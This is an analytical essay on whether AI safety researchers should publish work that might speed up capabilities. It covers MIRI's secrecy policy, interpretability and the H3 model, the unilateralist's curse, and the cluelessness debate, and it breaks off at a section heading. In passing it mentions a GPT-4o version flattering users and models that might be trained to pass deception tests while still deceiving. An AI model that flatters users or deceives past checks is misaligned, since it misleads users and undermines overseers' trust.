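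Their results are more useful for choosing problems. If a kind of safety improves whenever models get larger, companies will probably deliver it anyway, and safety researchers can work on problems that larger models won't solve. Researchers need to review these choices regularly because the correlations between safety and capabilities change. Some older robustness tests may have measured something separate from capabilities in earlier models, but they no longer seem to. The models in this study, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, are far weaker than the best current ones, so some of the figures in the table may also be out of date.

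The results also weaken the case for X-risk sheets. For most of the fields they studied, Ren and colleagues wrote out plausible arguments both for and against the work being distinct from capabilities. They concluded that such arguments were a poor guide to the correlations they later measured. An author who fills in a sheet relies mostly on arguments of this kind.

### MIRI's decision to stop publishing by default

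Some research is too abstract for any benchmark to measure. In November 2018, MIRI announced that most of its results would stay internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit for safety. Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, gave the reasons in *2018 update: our new research directions*.

MIRI was trying to clear up basic confusions, such as what it means to aim a powerful AI at a goal. Soares thought the answers might turn out to be like interval arithmetic, a way of calculating with upper and lower bounds that shows how large the rounding errors could be. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster. In that case, he thought MIRI should spread its ideas as widely as possible. But they might also be like probability theory, which can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself but was central to discovering the methods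 that can. He didn't think anyone could tell in advance which kind of idea MIRI had, and he thought it might take five or ten years to find out.

He saw less reason for secrecy if AGI was close, because abstract ideas would then have little time to influence how people built it. But MIRI's staff disagreed about how close AGI was, and he didn't want a policy that was safe only if it was close.

MIRI also meant secrecy to speed up its research. Several researchers, including Soares, had noticed that they were avoiding ideas whose risks they hadn't yet thought through. At MIRI retreats where everyone agreed to keep the discussions private, people said they could think more freely. They could share an idea with colleagues before deciding whether it was dangerous. They also spent less time explaining half-finished ideas to outsiders, most of whom had shown little interest.

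Soares expected substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit researchers and judge their ability, it would get less feedback, and donors would have less information for judging its work. Other safety researchers would also lose access to its ideas. He still expected MIRI's own research to go faster overall. In *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (Axios, 2018), Jack Clark, then policy director of OpenAI, said the step seemed useful, if only because it would generate data on what happens when an organisation does this.

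So far it has not generated much. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) reported that research had "continued apace" and that recruitment was succeeding, with three new research staff. That suggests the policy hadn't deterred everyone, but the review came out only six months after the announcement. Soares and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky later came to feel that their past alignment research had failed, and MIRI moved towards policy and public outreach. One reader of the *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* welcomed the change because alignment research seemed too slow to keep up with capabilities.

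This failure is weak evidence against secrecy. MIRI was working on very hard problems, and the theories it had published before 2018 were of no practical use to most AI researchers either. But it is hard to learn from research that outsiders can't see. MIRI might have failed because it lacked outside criticism, because its ideas were poor, or because nobody could have solved the problems in time.

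### When to publish interpretability research

Soares later made a more limited case for secrecy in interpretability, which he considers some of the best safety research that many people can contribute to in small steps. He guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would greatly improve capabilities, and thought that closing it off would slow its growth. But he expected that, if the research succeeded well enough to matter, it would lead to serious capabilities improvements before it made AI safe, and would have to go private before then. He would like researchers in different organisations to share their findings freely while promising not to use them to advance capabilities. He also thinks it is much more urgent to stop people publishing work that advances capabilities directly.

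Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, trying to work out what an individual researcher should do, described three ways in which interpretability could help capabilities. It could directly reveal how to make a model better, although they knew of no case where an attempt to make a network more interpretable had also made it more capable. It could inspire someone else's design, which they thought had happened twice. It could also help engineers improve a model faster by showing them more of what it has learned. They suspected that interpretability had done little for capabilities only because it wasn't yet good enough to be very useful for anything, and that its usefulness for capabilities and for alignment would grow together.

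Their advice depends on the type of result:

- Fundamental insights into how networks work carry the most risk, because they could lead to new designs or training methods.
- Methods for detecting something inside a model carry less, because they don't usually suggest how to build a better one.
- Another example of something already known, such as one more circuit (a group of parts in a network that work together on a task), carries very little.

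A researcher can also choose how widely to share her work. She can send it to a few trusted people, post it on a forum where many readers care about alignment, put it in a public archive, or submit it to a major conference. Most of the direct benefit for alignment comes from a fairly small group of specialists, so Hobbhahn and Chan recommend starting with a small circle when a result is risky. They add that having published minor results without causing harm is little evidence that a major one will be harmless, because a few publications probably account for most of the impact.

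Some results could also lose their value if too many people knew about them. If safety researchers publish a good test for deception, developers may train their models to pass it, and the models may still deceive people in ways that the test doesn't cover. Hobbhahn and Chan therefore suggest holding some tests in reserve.

They also collected opinions from other researchers, who disagreed widely. One thought that nearly all interpretability work should be published and that the field had much bigger things to worry about. Another guessed that reliably detecting deception would require understanding language models well enough to write one as good as GPT-2 by hand. This researcher thought anyone with that understanding would probably also see how to build far better models, and so wanted confidentiality agreements in place early. Stephen Casper thought that if a project is too risky to publish,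 it is often better not to do it. Neel Nanda also cared more about which projects people choose than about what they publish. He would ask whether a result directly helps someone working on capabilities without improving anyone's understanding of models, but he considered less direct effects too hard to trace.

Casper's advice links withholding to avoidance, because withheld results can leak and a researcher can prevent that by not doing the work. But avoiding the work only makes sense if she could do something nearly as useful instead. The fundamental insights that Hobbhahn and Chan consider riskiest are also the ones that could help alignment most, so avoiding them may set alignment back far more than giving up a routine project would.

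### When anyone can publish

If a careful researcher withholds a result, someone less careful may still publish it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) studies situations in which several well-meaning people can each take an action that affects everyone. If each acts on their own judgement, someone will take the action more often than is best for the group.

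Suppose five teams independently discover the same dangerous result, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five withhold it is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so there is a 67% chance that at least one team publishes. With ten teams, that chance rises to 89%. For five teams to have only a 20% chance that at least one publishes, each team's chance of error would have to fall to about 4%.

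Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares publishing a dangerous result to winning an auction. The winning bidder valued the item most, and so may well have paid too much. Similarly, the first team to publish may be the one that most underestimated the danger. If that team suspects that others found the same result and kept quiet, it should treat their silence as a sign that publishing may be dangerous.

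Teams can do better by consulting one another before they publish. Suppose each team also has a 20% chance of wrongly judging a safe result dangerous. The outcome then depends on how many of the five have to agree:

| Who must approve publication | Chance of publishing a dangerous result | Chance of withholding a safe result |
|---|---|---|
| Any one team | 67% | 0.03% |
| At least three teams | 6% | 6% |
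| All five teams | 0.03% | 67% |

A majority vote prevents most of the harm and still releases 94% of the safe results. If every team has a veto, the problem is reversed, and the most pessimistic team decides. This is a good argument for the kind of trusted network Soares wants, but a weaker one for secrecy in general. The argument assumes the teams make independent mistakes. If they all read the same forums and have the same blind spots, the chance of publication when each team decides alone falls below 67%, but voting also helps less.

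People can reduce the unilateralist's curse without voting. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that people who know they are fallible will act more cautiously, so the curse mainly affects those who don't allow for their own mistakes. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes the more basic objection that people who acted without the consent of others have often done good. It also says that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't support their principle of conformity, under which people would defer more to the group.

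The 67% figure also applies only to results that really are dangerous, and doesn't account for how common those are. If only one result in 100 is dangerous, requiring all five teams to agree would hold back about 66 of the 99 safe results to stop the dangerous one. That would be worthwhile if the dangerous result did enormous harm, but not if it only made better AI arrive a week sooner.

### The H3 case

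Chan says the H3 language model was one reason he and Hobbhahn discussed publication. H3 is a useful test because its designers openly credited interpretability research.

Most language models use attention, which lets a model compare each word in a text with the others. With attention, a text ten times longer needs about 100 times as much computation. H3, released in December 2022, mostly replaces attention with a state space model, which keeps a running summary of the text. In a design like this, computation grows only slightly faster than length, so a 10,000-word text needs about 13 times as much as a 1,000-word one.

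H3's designers drew on Anthropic's research into induction heads, parts of a network that find an earlier appearance of the current word and copy what came after it. Earlier state space models were bad at this kind of recall, and H3's designers used it as a test during development of their own. Poli and colleagues, who also credited interpretability, then built on H3. So capabilities researchers found a safety-minded group's explanation of one kind of model useful for designing another.

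It is less clear how much they gained. In 2023, Chan wrote that he knew of no interpretability-inspired advance that had made it into the best models or kept its benefits as models grew. He didn't think H3 should change anyone's mind much in either direction. Most clever designs fail at scale, whatever inspired them. If one in 50 succeeds, there is a 90% chance that five will all fail, so a handful of failures can't show that interpretability is a worse source of ideas than others. And a single success could have a very large effect. Chan was also writing less than a year after H3 came out, which is a short time to find out whether a new design works at scale.

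Hendrycks wants safety researchers to minimise externalities, but he doesn't object to interpretability. He said he couldn't name a leading model whose accuracy had improved because of it, and he called it reliably beneficial. His rule is about measured effects on capabilities, and he saw none. Soares worries about what interpretability will reveal once it works much better, so its record so far does little to reassure him.

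A commenter on the H3 case, more pessimistic than either of them, agreed that interpretability had hardly ever led to lasting capability gains, but thought it had done just as little for alignment and that far more papers were about using it for capabilities. The commenter recommended studying something directly relevant to safety, such as what a model values, instead of networks in general. Someone else replied that the two kinds of progress may not be equally difficult. If there are many ways to make AI more capable, finding one more may add little, while a single workable way to align it could be extremely valuable.

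Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, gives more evidence that interpretability can improve models, though he sees this as a reason to do more interpretability research. In 2013, for example, Zeiler and Fergus used a method for explaining what an image classifier responds to, which led them to the best ImageNet classifier of the time. Potts also credits interpretability with better vision models, better ways to steer language models, and H3 and a similar model, BASED. He even includes studies of how models keep track of word order, which helped make it possible for models to handle very long texts.

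Potts says he still can't point to a success story on safety. When a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o began flattering its users excessively, people noticed from its behaviour, and the company fixed the problem by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody learned anything useful by looking inside the model.

Potts uses the word "interpretability" broadly. Much of his list comes from people who studied models in order to improve them, so it doesn't show how often safety researchers advance capabilities by accident. This makes the list less awkward for anyone who defends interpretability as safety research, even though the gains in capabilities seem to have come first. H3's debt to Anthropic also doesn't show that its designers would have failed without it, since they might have noticed the problem with recall in some other way. The case makes it hard to deny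 that techniques can spread from safety to capabilities, but it gives little idea of how much this speeds up AI.

### What caution costs

Critics of withholding say that it would slow safety research much more than capabilities. One applies the share argument: safety researchers add little to capabilities, so if an end to publishing halved the speed of safety research, that loss would far outweigh the slight slowdown in capabilities. The halving is an assumption, and a rule covering only the riskiest results would slow safety research less. Another critic points out that extra time is only valuable if people use it well. If safety researchers stopped publishing, less useful work would get done in that time, and it would be harder to involve academics, whose support has mattered for policy.

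Researchers also learn by publishing. Hobbhahn and Chan note that people check their findings more carefully and explain them better when they know others will read them, and that readers can point out mistakes. A false result that stays within a small group may mislead it for years. Casper adds that many methods for making models easier to understand also make them slightly worse at their tasks. He thinks it may be especially important to publish these methods, and they are the least likely to speed up capabilities.

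This view can burden newcomers most. Nanda says that people new to interpretability often get very stressed about doing harm, even though a first project without a mentor is unlikely to produce good research, let alone accidentally advance capabilities. One newcomer objected that a mistake could be irreversible, and decided to show some work to a more experienced person before publishing it. A commenter replied that almost every comment on the internet is irreversible, so what matters is how large the harm could be. Another warned that if people were expected to ask permission, many would feel too anxious to approach a senior researcher and would publish less.

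A closed network would make this harder still. In the comments on Hobbhahn and Chan's advice, one person argued that Anthropic's research on how language models work was excellent but probably harmful to publish, and that researchers should share such work only within a local group. Nanda thought publishing it had a large benefit because it could draw many more people into good interpretability research. When someone asked how a local group would work outside a single organisation, the first commenter had no good answer, "especially not for independent folk or small orgs".

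## The view that nobody can tell whether the total effect is good or bad

People who think the side effects are small and people who want researchers to avoid them disagree about the numbers, but both think it makes sense to estimate them. DiGiovanni thinks no estimate is justified if it has to cover everything the research leads to, including effects in the far future. In his view, we have no better grounds for calling the total effect good than for calling it bad or neutral. He doesn't claim that the effects are small or that the good ones balance the bad ones.

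### Simple and complex cases

The worry is older than AI safety, and in 2000 the philosopher James Lenman used it against consequentialism, the theory that the right action is the one with the best consequences. According to *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, he objected that we are almost entirely clueless about what our actions will lead to. Suppose a researcher stops to give a stranger directions. The stranger catches an earlier bus, meets someone on it and has children who would not otherwise have existed. Centuries later, one of their descendants might become a tyrant or cure a disease. Either would matter far more than the few minutes the stranger saved.

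In *Cluelessness*, Hilary Greaves (2016) argued that this kind of ignorance is harmless. The researcher has no reason to think that helping the stranger is more likely to produce a tyrant than walking past, because for every story in which helping does, there is an equally plausible one in which walking past does. She can therefore treat the unknown effects as cancelling out on average and decide based on the minutes saved.

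Greaves calls such cases simple. In complex cases, people have specific reasons to expect important effects in both directions, and those reasons are not symmetric. Publishing a safety method is a complex case, because nothing suggests that its benefit as a safeguard and its harm through faster AI progress are equally large. Greaves thinks this is a pressing problem for effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. On her slides, she adds that the problem also affects non-consequentialists, because any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight.

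*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* rejects the distinction and concludes that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes. For research on AI, it hardly matters who is right about the stranger and the bus, since there are already known ways such research could cause harm and known ways it could bring benefit.

Greaves described a predicament but left open what to do about it. In *Maximal Cluelessness*, Andreas Mogensen applied a permissive decision rule, the maximality rule, to it and concluded that many priorities effective altruists recommend are hard to defend. DiGiovanni uses the same rule.

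### The argument from unawareness

DiGiovanni's argument, which he set out in a series of forum posts in 2025, starts from unawareness. This is worse than not knowing which of several outcomes will happen, because some outcomes haven't occurred to us at all and we can describe others only coarsely. "Misaligned AI takes over", for example, covers both a future with nothing of value in it and one full of AI systems that lead good lives.

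To compare two strategies under these conditions, he proposes the following steps:

1. List the hypotheses about the future that you are aware of, and add a catch-all for everything you haven't thought of.
2. Break each hypothesis into more detailed versions and give each version a value.
3. For each strategy, keep every way of assigning probabilities to those versions that your evidence allows, instead of choosing one.
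4. Calculate the strategy's expected value under each assignment, which gives you a set of numbers instead of a single one.

One strategy is better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every assignment of probabilities. If each strategy does better under some assignments, and we have no good reason to rule any of those assignments out, the two strategies are incomparable.

Suppose publishing a method would do either 10 units of good or 15 units of harm, and withholding it would do neither. Publishing has an expected value of zero if the chance of the good outcome is 60%. If a researcher's evidence is consistent with any chance from 40% to 80%, the expected value could be anywhere between −5 and +5. If she insisted on a single figure, she might pick 65%, get +1.25 and publish. But if nothing in her evidence favours 65% over 55%, she could equally have picked 55%, got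 −1.25 and withheld the method. DiGiovanni objects to single figures because they are arbitrary in this way, and he would object equally to an average of the whole range.

Being unable to compare two options is different from finding them equally good. If publishing and withholding were exactly equal, a sure bonus of 1 unit for publishing would make it the better choice. But if the expected value of publishing is somewhere between −5 and +5, the bonus only moves that range to between −4 and +6, and the researcher still can't decide. DiGiovanni gives the example of an open letter in favour of pausing AI development, which nearly 34,000 people signed. Suppose someone with no idea whether a pause would raise or lower the risk learned that the number of signatures had grown to 40,000. DiGiovanni thinks this person would have slightly more evidence for the pause but still no idea whether it would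 raise or lower the risk.

The rule causes few problems when the ranges are narrow, so much depends on why DiGiovanni thinks they are wide. One reason is that the hypotheses we know about aren't a random sample, because we notice the ones that interest us or hear them from friends and the founders of our communities. If these hypotheses favour a project, the ones we don't know about might support it too or be much less favourable, and we can't tell how biased our sample is. Suppose someone who campaigns for the welfare of digital minds learns that public sympathy could make it easier for a misaligned AI to take over. DiGiovanni asks how much more pessimistic this should make them about the possibilities they haven't thought of, and sees no principled answer.

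A commenter thought the example showed the opposite, arguing that the takeover story needs several specific things to go wrong, and that failing to find a more plausible problem after a hard search is some evidence that there isn't one. The commenter also expects most interventions to have small effects or none. DiGiovanni has since clarified that the mere possibility of an undiscovered objection isn't enough for his argument. He thinks we have positive reasons to expect weighty undiscovered considerations on both sides, and only ambiguous evidence about which side they favour on balance.

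His other reason is that describing the future more carefully wouldn't solve the problem. Ten yes-or-no questions about how AI develops would divide the possible futures into 1,024 categories, more than people can think clearly about. Each category would still be broad enough to contain both very good and very bad futures.

Greaves, whose distinction DiGiovanni builds on, doesn't go this far. She and William MacAskill argued in 2021 that no plausible amount of imprecision would undermine their case for focusing on the far future. They didn't think any reasonable assignment of probabilities would imply that $100 spent on reducing AI risk saves as little as a thousandth of a life. DiGiovanni replies that they greatly underestimate how often such work could backfire.

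### A research programme that could go either way

He illustrates the argument with a programme of safety research meant to stop AI systems from taking over. For simplicity, he assumes that the programme matters mainly because it changes the chances of four kinds of future. In three of them, rogue AI, benevolent humans or malevolent humans settle space and fix their values there permanently. The fourth covers everything else. The programme's total effect is the sum of the four changes in probability, each multiplied by the value of that kind of future.

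In one version, the programme lowers the chance of rogue AI by 2 percentage points and raises the chance of benevolent humans by 1 point and of everything else by 0.9 points. DiGiovanni's table doesn't list the change for malevolent humans, but the four changes have to add up to zero, so it must be a rise of 0.1 points.

| Kind of future | Change in probability | Value | Contribution | Value with one change | Contribution |
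|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI | −0.020 | 0.7 | −0.0140 | 0.7 | −0.0140 |
| Benevolent humans | +0.010 | 2.0 | +0.0200 | 0.2 | +0.0020 |
| Malevolent humans | +0.001 | −0.2 | −0.0002 | −0.2 | −0.0002 |
| Everything else | +0.009 | 0.0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0 |
| Total | 0 | | **+0.0058** | | **−0.0122** |

The two calculations differ only in the value of a future shaped by benevolent humans, and this difference makes the second total negative. In both, the programme reduces the probability of a takeover by rogue AI by the same amount. But only half of the probability taken away from a takeover goes to benevolent humans, and in the second calculation they create a less valuable future than the AI would have. DiGiovanni thinks this is possible because well-meaning people might be stubborn about philosophy and settle on poor values too early.

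With the other figures fixed, the programme does more good than harm if the benevolent future is worth more than 1.42. The reversal also depends on giving a future under rogue AI a fairly high value of 0.7. If that value were below 0.09, the programme's total effect would be positive even in the pessimistic calculation. Many safety researchers would put it close to zero, so these two calculations give them no reason to doubt their work.

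Another pair is more troubling for them, because in it the future under rogue AI is worth 0. A benevolent human future is worth 0.6, a malevolent one −0.1 and everything else 0.5. In both cases, the programme makes benevolent humans 1 point more likely and malevolent humans 0.5 points more likely. If it also lowers the chance of rogue AI by 0.5 points, the total is +0.0005. If it backfires and raises that chance by 0.5 points, the total is −0.0045. It could backfire by speeding up AI, making companies complacent or drawing researchers away from better work, and safety researchers already worry about all three.

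In the remaining pair, the programme lowers the chance of rogue AI by 0.2 points in both calculations. The total is +0.0010 if all of that probability goes to benevolent humans, but −0.0003 if four-fifths of it goes to other bad outcomes, such as a war with new weapons. A researcher therefore needs to know both how good the different futures are and whether her work makes the better ones more likely. DiGiovanni thinks people often check one of these and take the other for granted.

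He calls the inputs "wild guesses", and they can't show that this programme is harmful or even that it's unclear whether its total effect is good or bad. They show that someone who accepted ranges this wide couldn't say whether the programme or doing nothing would be better, so the example doesn't support withholding research. Someone with good reasons for narrower ranges could still judge which is better.

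Uncertainty about one project can also make the value of others uncertain. Suppose a training course does 2 units of good under every assignment of probabilities, but persuades a researcher to abandon a project worth from −5 to +5, depending on the assignment. Under the assignment where her project was worth +5, the course does 3 units of harm, so by DiGiovanni's rule it is no longer better than nothing. Earlier, Christiano named crowding out better work as the most likely way for his research to do harm. On DiGiovanni's view, crowding out someone else's work can be a problem even if nobody knows whether that work was good.

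### The 2026 competition

The EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, invited people to criticize the argument during *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026), which ran from 17 to 23 August. *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026) reports 76 essays. Elliott Thornley won first place. He accepted most of DiGiovanni's framework but argued that DiGiovanni's conclusion didn't follow from it.

Thornley imagines a claim about which you know so little that your evidence allows any probability from below 1% to above 99%. You can take a bet that saves 100 people if the claim is true, take a bet that saves 100 people if it is false, or save one person for certain. Neither bet beats the certain rescue under every probability. If the claim has only a 0.5% chance of being true, for example, betting on it saves half a person on average. But if you toss a coin to decide which bet to take, you save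 50 people on average whatever the probability is. The coin toss beats the certain rescue under every probability, so you should prefer it by DiGiovanni's own rule. This contradicts the view that we are never justified in preferring one action to another.

More generally, if an option isn't the best under any assignment, some random mixture of the other options beats it under all of them. The researcher with the 40–80% range might consider publishing a watered-down version of her method, which would do either 4 units of good or 8 of harm. This is better than withholding the method at some probabilities and better than publishing it in full at others, so DiGiovanni's rule doesn't rank it below either. But it is never the best of the three, and tossing a coin between full publication and withholding beats it at every probability from 40% to 80%.

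Thornley would therefore have her avoid the compromise and choose an option that is uniquely best under at least one assignment of probabilities. She could find one by using the probabilities she would give if forced to name them. However, publishing and withholding both meet this condition, so he has ruled out a poor compromise without answering her original question.

Jesse Clifton, one of the judges, liked the argument but thought being best under a single assignment was very weak support for an option. Staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be best under one assignment and terrible under another, which would favour leaving to campaign for a pause. He also disliked having to prefer the coin toss, because that preference disappears as soon as the coin lands. Thornley had written that clueless people end up almost where they began, maximising expected value. He agreed that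 this might have been an overstatement after a commenter pointed out that clueless people could no longer claim to have found the best option.

Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, attacked the maximality rule itself. In *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, he points out that a single assignment is enough to stop one action from ranking above another. If an action's expected value could be anywhere from slightly below zero to a million, it doesn't rank above doing nothing under the rule. If trivial evidence then moves the bottom of the range slightly above zero, the action becomes better without qualification. Vinding would like preferences to come in degrees, as beliefs do. One simple measure divides the sum of the lowest and highest expected values by the difference between them. A range from −1 to 100 gives 99 ÷ 101, or about 0.98, where 1 means fully better than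 doing nothing and −1 means fully worse.

This is a natural way to treat a project that nearly all the evidence supports, but it would not justify the research programme above. If every combination of DiGiovanni's guesses is possible, the programme's total effect lies between about −0.085 and +0.092, and Vinding's measure gives about 0.04. Vinding accepts that a comparison may be too vague to make when the result is this close to zero.

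Clifton raised a technical objection. To compare two uncertain actions, Vinding suggests looking at the midpoints of their ranges. Suppose actions A and B have these expected values under four assignments, and some distant event that neither action affects adds the amounts in the third row:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Midpoint of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
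| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| Distant event | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | |
| A with the event | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| B with the event | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The event adds the same amount to both A and B, yet A has the higher midpoint without it and B has the higher midpoint with it. Vinding, who supplied this example, thinks the reversal may be defensible and is in any case less implausible than the veto. He also says midpoints are only one way to measure degrees of preference.

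He advises doing research that improves our estimates, and building up money and capable people that altruists can use once they know more. DiGiovanni replies that even these strategies could have large unintended effects on who controls the future. The AI companies that grew out of concern about AI risk are one example.

The other second-place essay, by an entrant called Impartial Partially, defended bracketing, which means basing a decision only on the consequences we aren't clueless about. In this version, you ask for each person separately whether an action would be better or worse for them, set aside everyone for whom you can't tell, and add up the effects on the rest. A safeguard that protects today's users from fraud would count in favour of publishing, while someone who might live in the year 3000 would usually be set aside. One judge found this approach more plausible after reading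 the essay but doubted that it would settle many real choices, because even a donation for malaria nets seems to be good for some people in the far future and bad for others.

The judges withheld a prize of up to $50,000 for an outstanding solution, saying that their minds had not been significantly changed. This is weak evidence that the argument is sound, because the judges were already committed to the view. They were DiGiovanni; Clifton, whom DiGiovanni credits with some of the argument's key points; and Mogensen, who had defended a similar conclusion.

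### Acting on a best guess

Another entrant rejected ranges altogether and defended acting on a best guess. People eat sandwiches even though they can't list everything that could happen as a result, or prove that they haven't overlooked some way in which the sandwich will kill them. The entrant argued that if this unawareness doesn't paralyse us when we eat, it shouldn't paralyse us when we think about the far future, which is only a harder version of the same problem. Forecasters already give useful probabilities for unprecedented political events without a full list of possibilities.

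DiGiovanni agrees that the difference is one of degree, but thinks the degree is decisive. We know roughly how sandwiches affect bodies, and we have plenty of experience eating them. Small errors in that understanding don't change what we should do, but small changes to a model of the far future can change whether an action looks good or bad. Forecasters also find out whether their election predictions were right, while we have no such record for claims about how a paper published today will affect the world centuries after superintelligence arrives.

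The entrant also argued that people can have good reasons that they can't yet state. Mathematicians often believe a conjecture long before anyone proves it, and they tend to be right. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands a formal justification for every decision, but DiGiovanni says he asks only for more reason to favour one option than the other. Mathematicians can also check their intuitions when a proof arrives, which helps explain why people trust those intuitions.

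The deepest disagreement is over whether unknown considerations cancel out. The entrant imagines two hidden piles of heavy objects on a balance scale. We have slight reasons to think the left pile is heavier and different slight reasons to think the right one is, and the entrant expects the scale to balance on average. On this view, the extra 6,000 signatures on the open letter should change our judgment at least a little. DiGiovanni sees no reason to treat conflicting considerations as exactly equal just because we can't weigh them. Greaves allowed cancelling only where the evidence is symmetrical, so the entrant has to extend cancelling to cases where the evidence isn't symmetrical.

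Acting on a best guess is practical because it always gives an answer. But two researchers with the same evidence could have opposite best guesses about the same paper, and neither could show the other to be mistaken. DiGiovanni's approach would spare them that argument, though they would still have to decide whether to publish the paper. He rules out only an impartial comparison of all the consequences as a reason for the choice, so they could still decide on other grounds, such as a promise to a colleague.

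### Following cooperative norms

Ngo thinks people can act well without being able to predict the total consequences. He points out that a person can reasonably avoid foods that disgust them without knowing why evolution produced that disgust. Similarly, he thinks following cooperative instincts, such as the instinct towards honesty, will tend to help humanity cooperate and avoid pointless conflict, even though no one can model humanity's future in detail.

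DiGiovanni sees an important difference between disgust and cooperative instincts. Disgust developed because it helped people survive, and anyone can see whether people who trust it tend to stay healthy. Cooperative instincts developed in small groups, and nobody gets feedback on whether honesty improves the far future. Superintelligence would also create conditions unlike any in which those instincts have worked before. He adds that the founders of the AI safety movement presumably found it just as reasonable to expect that warning people about a danger would help avoid it. But Ngo himself has argued that the movement backfired in important ways.

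Ngo answers that the movement has had both failures and successes, and that what it learns from them may matter more than either. He compares the movement to an adolescent gaining experience. He also thinks people could have prevented many of its mistakes by relying more on the right norms and less on elaborate predictions. DiGiovanni doesn't see why the lessons should matter more than the damage already done. He doubts that anyone could work out how to found a movement that improves the far future, even with a theory of society as good as twentieth-century economics.

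DiGiovanni relies on a record of well-supported plans turning out to be harmful, so part of the dispute is about how often this happens. One forum user asked for a clear case in which people were confident that something was good and later became confident that it was bad. DiGiovanni had suggested early efforts to raise awareness of the risks from AI, but the user guessed that most people involved had always thought those efforts might do harm. If so, the case is better evidence that such effects are hard to predict than that confident judgements get reversed.

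Honesty could still guide researchers in some of these cases. Ngo objects when people at AI companies don't do what they said they would, and one can make that objection without knowing whether the acceleration was good or bad. Honesty is less useful for deciding whether to publish a result, because a researcher can be completely honest about what she is doing either way.

### Karnofsky's narrow margin

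Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, accepts much of the uncertainty but still thinks the work is worth doing. In 2025 interview remarks reproduced in *Why even experts don't know what to do about AI risk*, he said that the more we learn about all the considerations we should have had in mind, the closer the odds of doing good will get to "50+ε%", meaning barely better than even. He thinks AI safety is a great cause and is excited to work on it, but says he has to live with the possibility that his total impact will be negative. The post summarizes this as a 49% chance that he is making things worse, a more exact figure than he gave.

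Karnofsky suggests that odds of 60 to 40 may be reasonable for people with more limited aims, and recommends farm animal welfare or global poverty to anyone who wants a smaller but more reliably good impact. Work on AI can still have a higher expected value if the stakes are high enough. Suppose a poverty project has a 60% chance of doing 50 units of good and a 40% chance of doing 50 units of harm, for an expected value of +10. An AI project with a 51% chance of doing 1,000 units of good and a 49% chance of doing 1,000 units of harm has an expected value of +20. If its chance of doing good fell to 50.2%, its expected value would be only +4.

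So the case for the AI project can depend on less than a percentage point, and DiGiovanni would question whether anyone could know the odds that precisely. If the evidence allowed any probability from 45% to 55%, the expected value could be anywhere from −100 to +100. Even good odds wouldn't be enough if the harms were likely to be larger than the benefits.

People who take this uncertainty seriously have acted on it in different ways. According to *Why even experts don't know what to do about AI risk*, Clifton stepped down as executive director of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, in 2025 for similar reasons. Karnofsky has stayed at Anthropic. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he said he likes working out cheap ways to reduce risk there and hopes other companies will copy them. He usually advises people who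 ask about their careers to find several options that could each plausibly be the best, then choose one that suits them and that they have the energy to do.

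## Why possible harms and possible benefits are weighed differently

If the chances of doing good and harm are as close as Karnofsky thinks, a researcher's decision can depend on whether she gives a possible harm the same weight as an equally likely benefit of the same size. Many people in this debate accuse others of weighing the two unequally, but they disagree about which gets too much weight.

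Some think safety researchers are too easily deterred by unlikely harms, which fits Christiano's view that foreseeable harms are rarely large compared with benefits. One machine-learning practitioner wrote on a forum that they had learned a lot by working on ideas for better AI. They said that if they had avoided each idea for fear of bringing AGI closer, they would have understood AI less well and worried about it more, because their many untested ideas would all have seemed to work. They also said that avoiding these ideas wouldn't have delayed AGI at all.

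Others think researchers are too generous to their own work. A commenter in another discussion argued that safety researchers are biased towards speaking well of their field, their colleagues and anyone who might employ them. A researcher who thinks she has had an impressive insight will also lean towards publishing it, because her career, pay and status may depend on doing so.

In a third online exchange, one person wanted to go ahead with any project that has a clear, specific and strong benefit, unless someone can name an equally clear, specific and strong harm. This person gave the example of a firefighter, who doesn't stop to wonder what might happen if a burning wall gets wet. The other person saw no reason to treat direct and indirect effects differently. This person asks whether a reasonable, informed person could think the project is bad overall, and assumes the answer is yes until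 someone has worked through the details. Because the first standard requires critics to make the case for a harm and the second requires researchers to make the case for the project, two people could agree about every effect of a project and still reach opposite decisions.

The first person also compared safety research to preparing for a board game. A team that spends an hour studying the rules will probably beat a team that spends it watching television, even though neither gets any feedback before the game. The comparison is a good reply to the claim that planning is useless without feedback. But studying the rules doesn't help the other team, whereas safety research may help people who are advancing capabilities.

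### Harms that cannot be undone

A harm can deserve more weight than a benefit of the same size, for example because the harm may be permanent. A team that publishes a dangerous method can't take it back, but a team that withholds a useful one can usually publish it later.

Suppose a team has a new method, and publishing it has a 60% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 40% chance of doing 10 units of harm, for an expected value of +2. The team could instead wait a year, which would reduce the possible benefit from 10 to 9. If the team is sure to find out during that year whether the method is harmful, it will publish only if the method is safe, and the expected value of waiting is 60% of 9, or +5.4. If the team learns nothing and publishes anyway, the expected value is +1.4. Waiting is therefore better if the team has more than a 15% chance of finding out whether the method is harmful.

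This argument doesn't always favour caution, because a benefit can also be lost for good, as when a safeguard comes too late to prevent a disaster. The case for waiting depends on how much the team would learn and whether the benefit would still be available afterwards. If waiting cut the benefit from 10 to 3, even certain knowledge would be worth only +1.8, and the team should publish now.

### Harms to people who did not agree to the risk

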